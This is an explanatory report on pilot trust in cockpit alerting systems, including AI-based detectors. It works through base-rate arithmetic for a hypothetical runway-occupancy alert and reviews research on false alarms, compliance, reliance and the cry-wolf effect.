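# Pilot trust and false alerts from AI systems in the cockpit

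## What a cockpit alert is, how it can be wrong, and what trusting it means

Cockpit alerting systems draw pilots' attention to dangers and faults, such as another aircraft on a collision course, rising ground ahead or an overheating engine. They use lights, text, tones, recorded voices and sometimes a vibrating control column. Airliners have carried such systems for decades. Companies are now developing versions that use artificial intelligence (AI), software trained on examples, to detect these problems.

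An alert protects people only if the pilots act on it. Pilots may stop acting on alerts after many unnecessary ones, or stop looking for problems themselves if they have never known the system to miss any. The safety value of an alerting system therefore depends on both how often it errs and how its errors affect pilots' behavior.

### From sensor to action

A hypothetical AI system warns pilots during an approach to land that something is on the runway. A camera points along the runway, and software scores each image for evidence of an aircraft or a vehicle. When the score passes a level set by the designers, called the alert threshold, a voice alert sounds in the cockpit. The pilots judge whether to believe it. If they do, they go around, which means they break off the landing, climb away and try again.

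*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of transport aircraft, treats the technical part of this chain as a single function, whose design includes the sensor, the condition that triggers the alert, the processing and how the alert is presented. For the human part, Mumaw's *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* (2017), a NASA paper, lists five steps: noticing the alert, understanding it, choosing an action, giving that action the right priority and carrying it out.

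Mumaw then looked for the step that failed in 46 accidents and major incidents, and found a problem with alerting in 42 of them. Some events involved two hazards, so the cases add up to 54. In 17 cases no alert sounded for the hazard. In 11 the crew apparently did not notice the alert, in 6 they did not understand it, in 16 they chose the wrong action, and in 4 they carried out the right action badly. All of these flights went wrong, and Mumaw acknowledges that they don't measure how often crews handle alerts well. They show that the crew's response to a correct alert can fail at several points.

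The FAA ranks alerts by how quickly the crew must respond. A warning requires immediate awareness and response. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come a little later. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, so that a pilot looking out of the window still hears the alert. The most urgent warnings, which the FAA calls time-critical, have their own voice or tone and their own visual message in front of each pilot. A warning that the runway is occupied a few seconds before landing would presumably be time-critical.

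Three older systems supply much of the evidence on how pilots respond:

- **TCAS**, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them will pass too close. It first points out the traffic. If the danger grows it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, which the FAA classes as a time-critical warning despite its name.
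- **Terrain warning** systems alert when an aircraft is flying towards the ground without being in a position to land. The older ground proximity versions worked mainly from height and closing speed, and Mumaw found accidents in which they gave no alert for approaching terrain. Later versions add the aircraft's position and a stored map of the ground.
- **Stall warning** operates when the wing nears the angle to the airflow at which it loses lift. On many airliners a motor, the stick shaker, rattles the control column so that the pilot feels and hears it.

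### Four outcomes

On any approach the runway is either clear or occupied, and the system either alerts in time or does not.

| | Response needed (runway occupied) | No response needed (runway clear) |
|---|---|---|
| **System alerts** | Correct alert, if it comes in time to act on | False positive |
| **System stays silent** | Missed alert | Correct silence |

An alert that comes too late, such as a voice alert that sounds after touchdown, counts as a missed alert, also called a false negative.

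Engineers describe a detector with measures calculated from counts of the four outcomes. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports an experiment in which twelve student pilots used a simulated traffic display with a deliberately imperfect alert. In one condition, 80 aircraft crossed the display, 46 of them on conflicting courses. The alert flagged 36 of those 46 and missed 10. It also flagged 10 of the 34 harmless aircraft.

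The sensitivity of that alert, the share of real dangers for which it sounded, was 36 out of 46, or 78%. Its false positive rate, the share of safe cases in which it sounded, was 10 out of 34, or 29%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, was also 36 out of 46, because the system gave 46 alerts in all. The two figures of 78% agree only because the researchers had made misses and false positives equally common. They had also made danger much more common than it is in flight. The base rate, the frequency of the danger before any alert sounds, was 46 out of 80.

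Some writers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of safe cases that set off an alert (29% in this experiment), and others use it to mean the share of alerts that were wrong (22%). The two can differ greatly when danger is rare, so anyone reading a supplier's brochure needs to find out which one the supplier means.

### False alerts, nuisance alerts and a shadow

The people who certify aircraft divide false positives by cause, although a pilot who goes around for an empty runway may not care why the alert sounded. In the FAA's circular, a false alert is an incorrect one "caused by a failure of the alerting system including the sensor", such as an alert to a phantom aircraft produced by a damaged camera. A nuisance alert occurs when the system is "functioning as designed" but the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the situation. An example is an alert to a real aircraft that is already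 turning off the runway and will be gone long before the landing. The certification rule that the circular explains requires designers to minimise the effects of both.

Machine learning can produce an alert that doesn't fit neatly into the definition of either a false alert or a nuisance alert. Suppose that, when the sun is low, the function misclassifies a hangar's shadow on the runway as an aircraft. The camera works, and the processor runs the trained software exactly as the manufacturer delivered it. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component "can no longer function as intended". No such occurrence has taken place, because the software would have misclassified the same shadow on its first day, so the alert is not a false alert. It is also hard to call it a nuisance alert, because that requires the system to be functioning as designed, and its designers did not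 intend it to alert on shadows.

When an alert system uses hand-written rules, an engineer can explain a false alert. If a ground proximity system sounds over a ridge on a safe approach, the engineer can point to the limit that the aircraft crossed. The runway function, however, has no rule about shadows, and its response to them is a by-product of the images its developers trained it on.

"As designed" could mean "as built", which would make the shadow alert a nuisance alert. It could also mean "as the requirements state", in which case the alert results from a design error and neither definition covers it. The circular refers elsewhere to "a failure or error" in an alerting system, so the FAA was aware of the distinction, but its definition of a false alert mentions only failure. The first reading seems more practical, but the text allows either.

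The choice matters because different people count different things. A safety analyst estimates how often parts fail, but the shadow error has no such failure rate because it can recur whenever the light is right. A second camera running the same software would probably make the same mistake, so it would offer little protection. If the failure analysis omits the error because nothing failed, and the nuisance review omits it because nobody intended it, the error goes unrecorded but can still occur in the cockpit. It is safer to count every false positive first, under that name, and assign causes afterwards.

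Another reason to count false and nuisance alerts together is their effect on the crew. The FAA warns that frequent alerts of either kind add to the crew's workload, lower their confidence in the system and may lead them to ignore a real alert.

### Trust, compliance and reliance

"Confidence" can refer to what pilots think of a system or to what they do with it, and the research depends on distinguishing the two. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. A pilot may have this attitude towards a system but not use it, because there is no time or because switching it on isn't worth the effort.

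Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance with an alert system from reliance on it. Compliance means doing what an alert directs when it sounds. Reliance means assuming that all is well when the system is silent. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, describes reliance as the degree to which people dare to skip precautions when there is no alert. With the runway function, a pilot complies by going around when the voice alert sounds, and relies on the system by landing without checking the runway properly when it doesn't. False positives most directly affect compliance, while missed alerts most directly affect reliance.

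Usage varies. Wiczorek and colleagues also call the two responses "types of trust", and Lee and See use "reliance" for the use of automation in general. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* gives a good reason for the stricter usage, which is that researchers can observe compliance and reliance, and so can measure them without first guessing at their psychological cause.

A pilot can easily comply with an alert without trusting the system that gave it. A captain, for example, might have had three runway warnings at the same airport, all near sunset and all with the runway empty, and think the system is poor. When the warning sounds again at 300 feet, in haze, she still goes around at once. A needless go-around uses a few minutes and some fuel, whereas landing on top of another aircraft could kill everyone on board, and her airline's procedure requires her to go around anyway.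 A flight-data analyst would record perfect compliance. It would be a mistake to infer from this that she trusts the system, or that she would do the same if the procedure gave her some discretion.

An experiment supports this separation, though its participants were not pilots. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey had 56 people run a simulated chemical plant in 2010. Each worked with alarms that were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time and could not check them. When 70% or 90% of the alarms were right, people responded to more than nine in ten. Trust ratings, however, were lowest at 50% and higher at both ends, as if participants were rating how predictable the alarms were. Trust correlated modestly with the response rate (0.35), but perceived reliability correlated more strongly (0.65), and the analysis found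 no sign that perceived reliability affected responses through trust. A single rating scale is a crude measure of trust, and a pilot can often check an alert by looking out of the window. Still, the result should discourage anyone from using a trust questionnaire as a substitute for observing what people do.

The aim is calibrated trust rather than maximum trust. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. They link overtrust to what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse, relying on automation when one should not, and undertrust to disuse, rejecting automation that would have helped. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned,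 until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers.

Calibration has to be fairly fine-grained to be useful. Lee and See add that trust should distinguish between levels of capability and between the functions of a system. Our captain would be well calibrated if she trusted the runway function's alerts at noon, doubted them at sunset, and judged separately how far to trust the function when it gave no alert. A single overall level of trust, even if it was right on average, would be too low at noon and too high at sunset.

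### What AI changes

Developers fit a machine-learning component's behaviour to data instead of writing it as rules. They collect labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels well enough. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, note that engineers can inspect those numbers, but that the numbers interact in such complex ways that the component is in effect a black box to its user. Developers therefore have to state an operational design domain (the conditions in which the component is meant to work) and gather evidence that it works in those conditions. It is much harder for a pilot to learn which shadows a trained network will classify as aircraft than to learn roughly when a ground proximity system will sound.

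Assistants that give advice in words also make different kinds of errors. A resolution advisory is already advice, but it comes from a short fixed list. An assistant that composes sentences might recommend a diversion because of weather that poses no threat, which is a false positive. It might also identify a real danger but propose the wrong remedy, which would count as a correct alert in the four-outcome table. Anyone testing such an assistant therefore has to score the danger and the advice separately. The absence of a warning is also harder to interpret, because an answer can be useful on five points and omit a sixth. These problems arise even with AI that only assists the pilot, which is the lowest level in the classification used by EASA, the European regulator.

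Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, found more than a dozen companies working on AI-related software for cockpits. Some of the work is for airliners and military aircraft, but much of it is for general aviation (broadly, private and other non-airline flying), where Siff reports that some products are already on the market. The magazine's summary of the article names Daedalean's PilotEye, which detects collision hazards by vision and is the product most like the runway function, and Merlin Pilot, a virtual safety pilot with autonomous flight as a future capability. It is unclear from the summary whether either is in regular service or still on trial, and being on sale would not in itself show that a regulator had approved a product's alerts.

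The service record is clearer for automation without machine learning. Hobbs and Li describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It entered the fleet in 2014, and they credit it with saving 13 pilots. But one pilot in a study they cite thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

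### The runway example in numbers

The figures below for the runway function are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They don't describe any real product or airport.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Base rate: approaches on which the runway is occupied | 1 in 100,000 |
| Sensitivity: occupied runways for which the function alerts in time | 99% |
| False positive rate: safe approaches on which it alerts | 0.1% |
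| Approaches flown by one pilot in a year | 400 |

Testers who define "occupied" differently will report different results. This report treats a runway as occupied if an aircraft, vehicle or person would still be on it at touchdown if the crew did not go around. An alert about an aircraft that will turn off the runway before then is therefore a false positive. False positives are counted per approach, so five alerts on one safe approach count as one.

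If a manufacturer committed itself to the 99% detection rate and the 0.1% false-positive rate, they would become performance targets, which are numerical limits on missed alerts and false positives, and it would have to state the conditions in which they hold. The positive predictive value, the chance that the runway really is occupied when the voice sounds, depends on both rates and on the 1 in 100,000 chance that the runway is occupied in the first place.

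## Estimating how often an alert will be right

On the assumed figures, 100,000 approaches include one with an occupied runway and produce 0.99 correct alerts on average. The other 99,999 approaches are safe, and 0.1% of them produce a false positive, which makes about 100. The crews of those flights hear about 101 alerts between them, and roughly 1 alert in 102 is right. (Anyone who dislikes fractions of an alert can multiply by 100: 10 million approaches produce 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false positives.)

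Such a good detector is wrong so often because safe approaches vastly outnumber dangerous ones. False alerts on even a tiny fraction of the safe approaches far outnumber the alerts for real dangers.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for any set of figures. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. The share of all approaches with both a danger and an alert is *s* × *b*. The share with an alert and no danger is *f* × (1 − *b*). The positive predictive value is the first of these divided by their sum:

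**Positive predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))**

For the runway function this is 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00099999), or 0.98%.

The alert is still very informative. It is 990 times as likely to sound when the runway is occupied as when it is clear, so an alert raises the chance that the runway is occupied from 0.001% to about 1%. A pilot might well decide that a 1% chance of a collision justifies a go-around. Where to set the alert threshold depends on how much harm false alerts and missed alerts do.

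Even if the function caught every occupied runway, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 1 in 102 to 1 in 101. Only a lower false positive rate would make much difference. For half of alerts to be right, *f* × (1 − *b*) must equal *s* × *b*, which requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the assumed rate. For nine in ten to be right, the rate would have to be about 1 in 900,000.

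The low base rate has the opposite effect on silence, making it almost always correct. When the function gives no alert, the chance that the runway is occupied is about 1 in 10 million. This chance is so low largely because occupied runways are rare. A detector that missed half of them would still be wrongly silent only once in 200,000 approaches, so pilots could fly with it for years without finding out how poor it was.

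Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value, because the dangerous condition is so rare. They also noted that operators often respond slowly or not at all as a result. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied the argument to collision warnings for car drivers. They argued that even with good radar and algorithms, only a small proportion of alarms would precede a collision, because collisions are so uncommon. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier work on air traffic control suggesting that well over half the alarms may be false in some systems that predict conflicts between aircraft.

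### One pilot's career

A pilot who flies 400 approaches a year for 40 years flies 16,000 in all. On the assumed figures, she can expect 16 false alerts, or one every two and a half years, and 0.16 correct ones. Only about one pilot in seven would ever hear a correct alert, so most would learn about the system only from its false alerts.

These are averages, and the false alerts would probably cluster. If a hangar's shadow causes many of them, a pilot based at that airport might hear three in a month and come to doubt the function everywhere, while a colleague elsewhere hears none in ten years.

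### Three measures of false positives

People use three figures to describe how often a system alerts unnecessarily. Each divides the number of false positives by a different quantity.

| Measure | False positives divided by | Runway function (assumed figures) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Safe approaches | 1 in 1,000 |
| False positives per flight hour | Hours flown | 1 in 2,000 hours, if flights last two hours |
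| Share of alerts that are false | All alerts | 101 in 102 |

The hourly figure depends on the length of the airline's flights as well as on the detector. On eight-hour flights, the same function would produce one false positive in 8,000 hours, because the aircraft makes fewer approaches per flight hour. The function would look four times better, but each alert would be just as likely to be wrong.

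A supplier could truthfully call the runway function "99.9% accurate". Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, and the function is right on about 99,900 of every 100,000 approaches. On nearly all of these, the runway is clear and the function gives no alert. A system that never gave an alert would be 99.999% accurate, since it would be wrong only on the one approach with an occupied runway. A buyer would be badly mistaken to think "99.9% accurate" meant that 99.9% of alerts are right.

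A supplier could also report a positive predictive value that is accurate but misleading. If the test team parks a vehicle on the runway for half of its trial approaches, a detector with 99% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate will be right in 99.9% of its alerts. In service, the same detector is right in only one of every 102 alerts, because a vehicle is on the runway far less often. A positive predictive value therefore means little unless the supplier also states the base rate used to calculate it.

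### How the same alert changes in value

The base rate also varies from flight to flight. The next table keeps the function's sensitivity and false positive rate the same as before and changes only how often the runway is occupied. All the rates are invented.

| Situation | Chance that the runway is occupied | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet airport with few runway crossings | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
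| Original example | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 102 |
| Busy airport with frequent crossings | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| Crew has just heard the tower hurrying a slow aircraft off the runway | 1 in 100 | About 10 in 11 |

In the last row, the chance that the alert is right depends mostly on what the crew already know. Pilots who have been listening to the radio have good reason to believe an alert that they might reasonably doubt on a quiet morning.

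Weather is harder to allow for because it can alter all three inputs. In fog, the tower controller may be unable to see the runway, which makes an undetected vehicle more likely, but controllers may also leave more space between aircraft, which makes a slow aircraft ahead less likely. Fog also obscures the camera's view, so sensitivity falls. Low sun might raise the false positive rate without changing the base rate. If it rose tenfold to 1%, only about 1 alert in 1,000 would be right.

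An alert about an aircraft on the runway is also more likely to be right late in the approach. When the landing aircraft is at 1,000 feet, the one ahead may be rolling along the runway and about to turn off, so an alert will often prove unnecessary. At 100 feet, an aircraft on the runway will probably still be there at touchdown, but an alert this late leaves less time to act.

### Smoke alarms in the cargo hold

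Cargo smoke detectors show how rarely an alert can be right in service. Blake (2000), in *Aircraft Cargo Compartment Smoke Detector Alarm Incidents on U.S.-Registered Aircraft, 1974-1999*, searched for the FAA through the reports that US airlines must file whenever a fire detector sounds in flight. He counted a cargo smoke alarm in the cockpit as false if anything other than a cargo fire caused it, such as a broken wire or particles that resembled smoke, so his count includes nuisance alerts. Over the last five years of the period, he found 200 false alarms for every real fire or smoke event.

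The ratio is only approximate. Blake found at most two real events in any year, so adding or removing one would change the ratio considerably. In one of the two 1998 events, the smoke came from the smoke detector itself. The real events also came from accident and incident databases, while the service reports supplied only false alarms, and Blake could not tell how many incidents these records had missed.

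Eklund (1996), in *Estimated Detection System False Alarms from Cargo Compartment Fire Extinguisher Discharge Statistics*, estimated the alarm rate from how often crews fired the extinguishers. Airlines reported 30 discharged cargo bottles between July 1988 and June 1990. Eklund multiplied this by 3.33 to allow for unreported discharges, then divided by an estimate of departures by aircraft with the relevant type of hold, which gave 88 alarms per million departures. A rougher estimate of departures gave 63. He reasoned from accident records that genuine alarms almost certainly numbered no more than 0.5 per million departures.

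These detectors gave a false positive on fewer than 1 departure in 10,000, about one-eleventh of the rate assumed for the runway function. Even so, at most 1 alarm in 176 was genuine. Eklund's correction implies that airlines reported fewer than a third of discharges. If they under-reported false alarms to a similar degree, and fires were nearly always recorded in the accident databases, there were actually more than 200 false alarms for every genuine one in Blake's period.

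Later counts are of the same order of magnitude. The FAA's *Low False Alarm Cargo Compartment Fire Detector Prototype* (2008) put the ratio at about 100 to 1. The FAA's *Research Into Fire, Smoke or Fumes Occurrences on Transport Airplanes* (2017), which covers 2002 to 2011, attributed about 1% of warnings from holds that crews cannot reach in flight to actual fires. An earlier presentation of that research, *Research into Fire Smoke or Fumes Occurrences on Transport Airplanes*, from the 2016 International Fire & Cabin Safety Research Conference, counted 4 fires among roughly 800 warnings from all types of cargo bay, or 1 in 200. The 2017 report lists six or seven fires, which would bring the rate closer to 1 in 120. The records probably don't support an estimate more precise than 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

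Correct alarms are rare but very important. Three of the fires in the final report were on the main decks of freighters. All three aircraft were lost, and both pilots of one were killed. False alarms also have serious consequences. About 60% of the false warnings from inaccessible holds on passenger aircraft led to an unscheduled landing, and Blake quotes estimates of $30,000 to $50,000 for a diversion in the late 1990s. False warnings still occur. The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *B747 False Fire Warning Concerns* (2026) describes a captain's report of a false cargo fire warning at 35,000 feet in November 2025.

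The chance that a fire warning is genuine depends on which part of the aircraft it comes from. In the FAA data for 2002 to 2011, about 30% of engine fire warnings were genuine, compared with 2% of lavatory smoke warnings. Base rates don't explain all of this difference, because the detectors differ too. Engine detectors generally respond to heat, whereas those in cargo holds respond to airborne particles and can be set off by dust or fog.

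The FAA study classed 37% of the lavatory warnings as "false", but it used that word only for faults in the detection system, so the other 63% were not necessarily right. In about half of all the lavatory warnings, fumes from the aircraft's air systems had set off a working detector. Hardly any of the warnings came from a fire in the lavatory.

### What pilots learn without doing the sum

A figure such as 1 in 102 can influence what pilots do even though they don't calculate it with Bayes' rule in flight, because they remember how past alerts turned out. A pilot who has heard six alerts and found the runway clear each time has already learned that alerts are usually false.

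But pilots can't judge reliability well from memory when alerts are this rare. If 1 alert in 10 were right instead of 1 in 102, nearly one pilot in five would still hear 16 false positives in a row, and couldn't tell from experience that her alerts were ten times as likely to be right. Even if half of all alerts were right, a quarter of pilots would find that their first two were both wrong. The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, by contrast, heard or saw 46 alerts in about 14 minutes, nearly three times as many as the runway function would give in a whole career. Experiments that vary the share of false alarms can give people enough alerts to learn from in an afternoon, which airline flying would not.

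A pilot's memory may also contain a biased sample. After going around in haze, she may never find out whether the runway was occupied. Simulator training would bias the sample in the opposite direction, towards correct alerts. If her airline rehearsed one genuine runway alert a year, over 40 years she would remember 40 correct alerts from training and 16 false ones from flying. She might then conclude that the function is usually right. Experiments would be needed to show whether pilots combine the two in this way.

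The International Fire & Cabin Safety Research Conference presentation reports that crews responded to cargo fire warnings with the correct actions for a genuine warning, even though most were false. This bears on the objection, because crews who judged alarms only by how often they had been right ought to have ignored these. One possible reason they didn't is that few pilots had ever had a false cargo alarm. The FAA study found about 3 warnings per million flights from the inaccessible holds of larger passenger aircraft. At that rate, only about one pilot in twenty would get one in 16,000 flights, and even Eklund's much higher estimate implies only one or two per career. Crews facing their first cargo fire warning have a checklist and training to follow, and little personal reason to doubt the warning. The runway function, with its 16 false positives per career, would give them more reason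 to doubt its alerts.

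## Predicting how pilots respond to false and missed alerts

Alerts are rare in airline flying, so most of the evidence on how false and missed alerts change pilots' behaviour comes from simulators and laboratory tasks. Much of this work tests Meyer's idea that each kind of error weakens a different response.

### Meyer's model

In Meyer's account, a sensible operator's response to alerts (compliance) should depend on the positive predictive value, the chance that an alert is correct. The response to silence (reliance) should depend on the negative predictive value, the chance that silence is correct. False positives lower the positive predictive value and missed alerts lower the negative predictive value, so more false positives should reduce only compliance, and more missed alerts should reduce only reliance.

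A system that misses more dangers gives fewer correct alerts, so a larger share of its alerts are false if its false positive rate stays the same. For example, if the runway function's sensitivity fell from the assumed 99% to 50%, its positive predictive value would fall from 1 in 102 to about 1 in 201. A pilot who then complied less would still be behaving as Meyer predicts. Experimenters who want to separate the effects of misses and false alerts therefore have to control the predictive values, not just the number of errors.

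The broadest support for the model comes from *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), which pooled 22 publications on people using an imperfect aid while doing a second task. In the twelve that reported how often people acted on an alert without checking it, that rate rose by about 0.74 of a percentage point for each point of positive predictive value. In nine, people's willingness to accept silence without checking rose by 0.89 of a point for each point of negative predictive value. The two slopes did not differ significantly. Schuler also ran an experiment with 25 people in each of five conditions and found that they adjusted their responses to alerts and to silence separately.

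Some people seem to react more strongly to misses than to false alerts. Schuler describes a simulated chemical plant in which Gérard and Manzey lowered the positive predictive value from 90% to 70%, and unchecked compliance fell by roughly a quarter. A much smaller drop in the negative predictive value, from 98% to 93%, had the same effect on reliance. Gérard and Manzey thought that participants were especially keen not to overlook a real fault. But they had varied the predictive values by changing how often faults occurred. More frequent faults make alerts more trustworthy and silence less so, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two predictive values.

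### Slower responses, more checking and some ignored alerts

In a laboratory study, Getty and colleagues varied the predictive value of a warning and timed people's responses. Wickens and Colcombe cite this study when they describe the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people depend less on an alert as more of its alarms prove false.

Fighter pilots show the same tendency. *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (Cafarelli and Hansman, 2010) describes an experiment in which US Air Force F-16 pilots flew combat and non-combat missions in a high-fidelity simulator. A sensor warned them of missiles, and they could use it at two levels of automation. The work dates from at least 1998, when Cafarelli submitted a master's thesis with the same title.

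The researchers tested three false alarm rates. As the rate rose, the pilots trusted the sensor less, reacted to its warnings more slowly and preferred the lower level of automation, and more missiles hit their aircraft. Their reaction times seemed to level off at the higher rates. Even pilots who had little trust in the sensor preferred some automation to none. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this to the difficulty and danger of the task, which made even a poor warning useful.

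The pilots' preference for less automation may have made them less safe, because the higher level of automation improved survival in the scenarios tested. Even a crew that responded correctly to every runway alert could, after enough false ones, choose a less protective setting if the manufacturer offered one.

People can also respond to doubtful alarms by checking them. In four experiments that Schuler summarises, Manzey and colleagues simulated a chemical plant control room with alarms that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. When few alarms were right, many participants ignored nearly all of them if they couldn't check them, but far fewer if they could. Being able to check still reduced the number of ignored alarms when checking took more work, but participants ignored more alarms when their other task was more demanding.

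On a clear day, a pilot can check a runway alert by looking out of the window, so repeated false alerts are more likely to make her look before responding than to make her ignore the alert. At 300 feet in haze, she is busy flying and can see little, so her situation is closer to that of the participants who were busy or couldn't check.

In Schuler's pooled data, people switched from mostly checking alerts to mostly following them when about 70% were right, though the checking figures for alerts came from only three publications. Only 1 in 102 of the runway function's alerts was right, far below that level. If pilots treated these alerts like laboratory alarms, they would check nearly every one they had time to check.

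Averages also hide large differences between people. Bliss found in the 1990s that just under 10% of participants followed an all-or-nothing strategy, ignoring every alarm when 25% of alarms were true or responding to every alarm when 75% were true. He later compared seven studies and found that people who couldn't check individual alarms were much more likely to respond to all of them.

Trust varies in a similar way. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) put 70 students in a simulated self-driving car that sometimes asked them to take over. In one condition, four of the car's eight requests were false. In another, it missed four of the eight requests it should have made. The students rated their trust every 25 seconds, and a clustering program sorted them into 31 "believers", whose trust tended to rise, 23 "oscillators", who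 reacted to whatever had just happened, and 16 "disbelievers", whose trust started low or fell. The program also used the car's error pattern as an input, so the groups partly reflect what the students had experienced. Even so, an average response time or trust score could hide a minority of pilots who have stopped trusting the system.

### Whether false alerts also damage reliance

The best-known challenge to Meyer's model is an experiment that Dixon, Wickens and McCarley described in a 2006 technical report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, and published in a journal the following year. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to track a target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge's reading left a permitted range, which happened on 40 of the 80 trials.

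One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. A third group's aid caught all 40 faults but gave false alerts on 32 of the 40 safe trials. The fourth group's aid never gave a false alert but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

According to Meyer's model, people with the false-alert aid should have doubted its alerts but ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, because it never failed to alert when it should have. They did doubt its alerts, taking 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a correct one, compared with 0.41 seconds in the perfect-aid group. They agreed with 93% of its correct alerts but only 35% of its false ones, so they must often have checked the gauge before answering.

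However, the group whose aid gave false alerts also tracked the target worse before any alert had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, while the no-aid and perfect-aid groups scored 98 and 131, though the report is inconsistent about which group had which score. Dixon and colleagues concluded that people were watching the gauge even when the aid was silent, so false alerts had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

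Missed alerts had the narrower effect Meyer predicts. People with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alerts in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect aid, and agreed with all of them. Between alerts, they watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the faults the aid missed. They also detected faults faster and more accurately overall than people with the false-alert aid. Their tracking error of 182 was not significantly different from the false-alert group's.

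The case against separate effects is weaker than it first appears. The false-alert aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, and only 56% of those alerts were right, so participants could usually expect an alert within seconds and knew they would need to check it. Looking at the gauge beforehand was a reasonable way to prepare. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but point out that preparation should have made participants decide faster, and they decided more slowly. They also suggest that the constant interruptions disrupted tracking, or that false alerts were so noticeable and annoying that they lowered trust in the whole aid.

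Participants' decisions when there was no alert show little sign of lost reliance. On safe trials without an alert, the false-alert group correctly reported no fault 92% of the time, compared with 93% in the perfect-aid group. But each participant in the false-alert group had only eight such trials, too few to settle the question.

Other experiments point to some overlap between the two effects. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded eye movements during simulated drone flights. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, but that the study had too little statistical power for a firm conclusion. Rice and McCarley (2011) also found false alarms more damaging than misses. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual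 scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested whether the two responses are independent. Schuler counts their study among those in which false alarms affected both.

The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment seem to have benefited from a system with more false alerts. This new group of 12 used a traffic display with a lower alert threshold than the first group's. The display missed 4 conflicts instead of 10, but flagged 16 harmless aircraft instead of 10. The new group's tracking error, a proxy for flight control, was 11% lower than the first group's, probably because they trusted the alerts to catch conflicts and spent less time watching the traffic.

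They were also far better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, scoring 3.38 on a standard measure of discrimination, compared with 1.89 in the first group. The alert itself was only slightly better, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the pilots' large improvement.

The abstract of that paper states that compliance fell as false alerts increased, but the evidence for this is weak. Response times did not differ overall between the two groups. The second group responded up to a second more slowly when the flying task was easy, and there was weaker evidence that it also slowed with an alert that had an intermediate "maybe" level. With the simple on-off alert, however, a separate analysis suggested that the second group complied more. Predictive value fell only from 78% to about 70%, so the experiment was a weak test of the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution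 in applying their result to systems in which most alerts are false.

These findings can probably be reconciled. Wickens and Colcombe's second group had more false alerts but fewer misses, and the benefit of fewer misses could have outweighed any loss of reliance that the false alerts caused. Dixon and colleagues' clearest evidence compares an aid that gave false alerts with a perfect one, so fewer misses could not have offset the harm.

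How easily people notice an error probably matters too. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) compared misses and false alarms on targets that people could easily judge for themselves, and found that the two had similar effects on trust. In harder tasks, people may notice more of the false alarms than the misses. For example, a crew can easily see that an alert is false if the runway is empty on a clear day, but may never know that the function missed a vehicle in haze if the aircraft passed clear of it.

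### The 70% rule

Wickens and Dixon concluded in 2007 that people do worse with an aid than without one if the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. Other researchers have often repeated this figure, but the evidence behind it does not support using it as a minimum requirement for a cockpit alert.

Wickens and Dixon collected experiments in which people did the same task with and without an imperfect aid, and fitted a line relating the aid's benefit to its reliability. On that line, aids less than about 70% reliable made performance worse than having no aid. According to Schuler, they used 35 data points from 20 studies, and reliability explained 41% of the variation in benefit.

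Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally for the FAA, using 12 studies. They estimated the crossover at 65%, close to the original estimate. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the results don't rule out a benefit from an aid that is wrong more often than it is right. They found no statistically reliable link between an aid's benefit and its sensitivity, false positive rate or positive predictive value, and could not derive a minimum standard for any of them.

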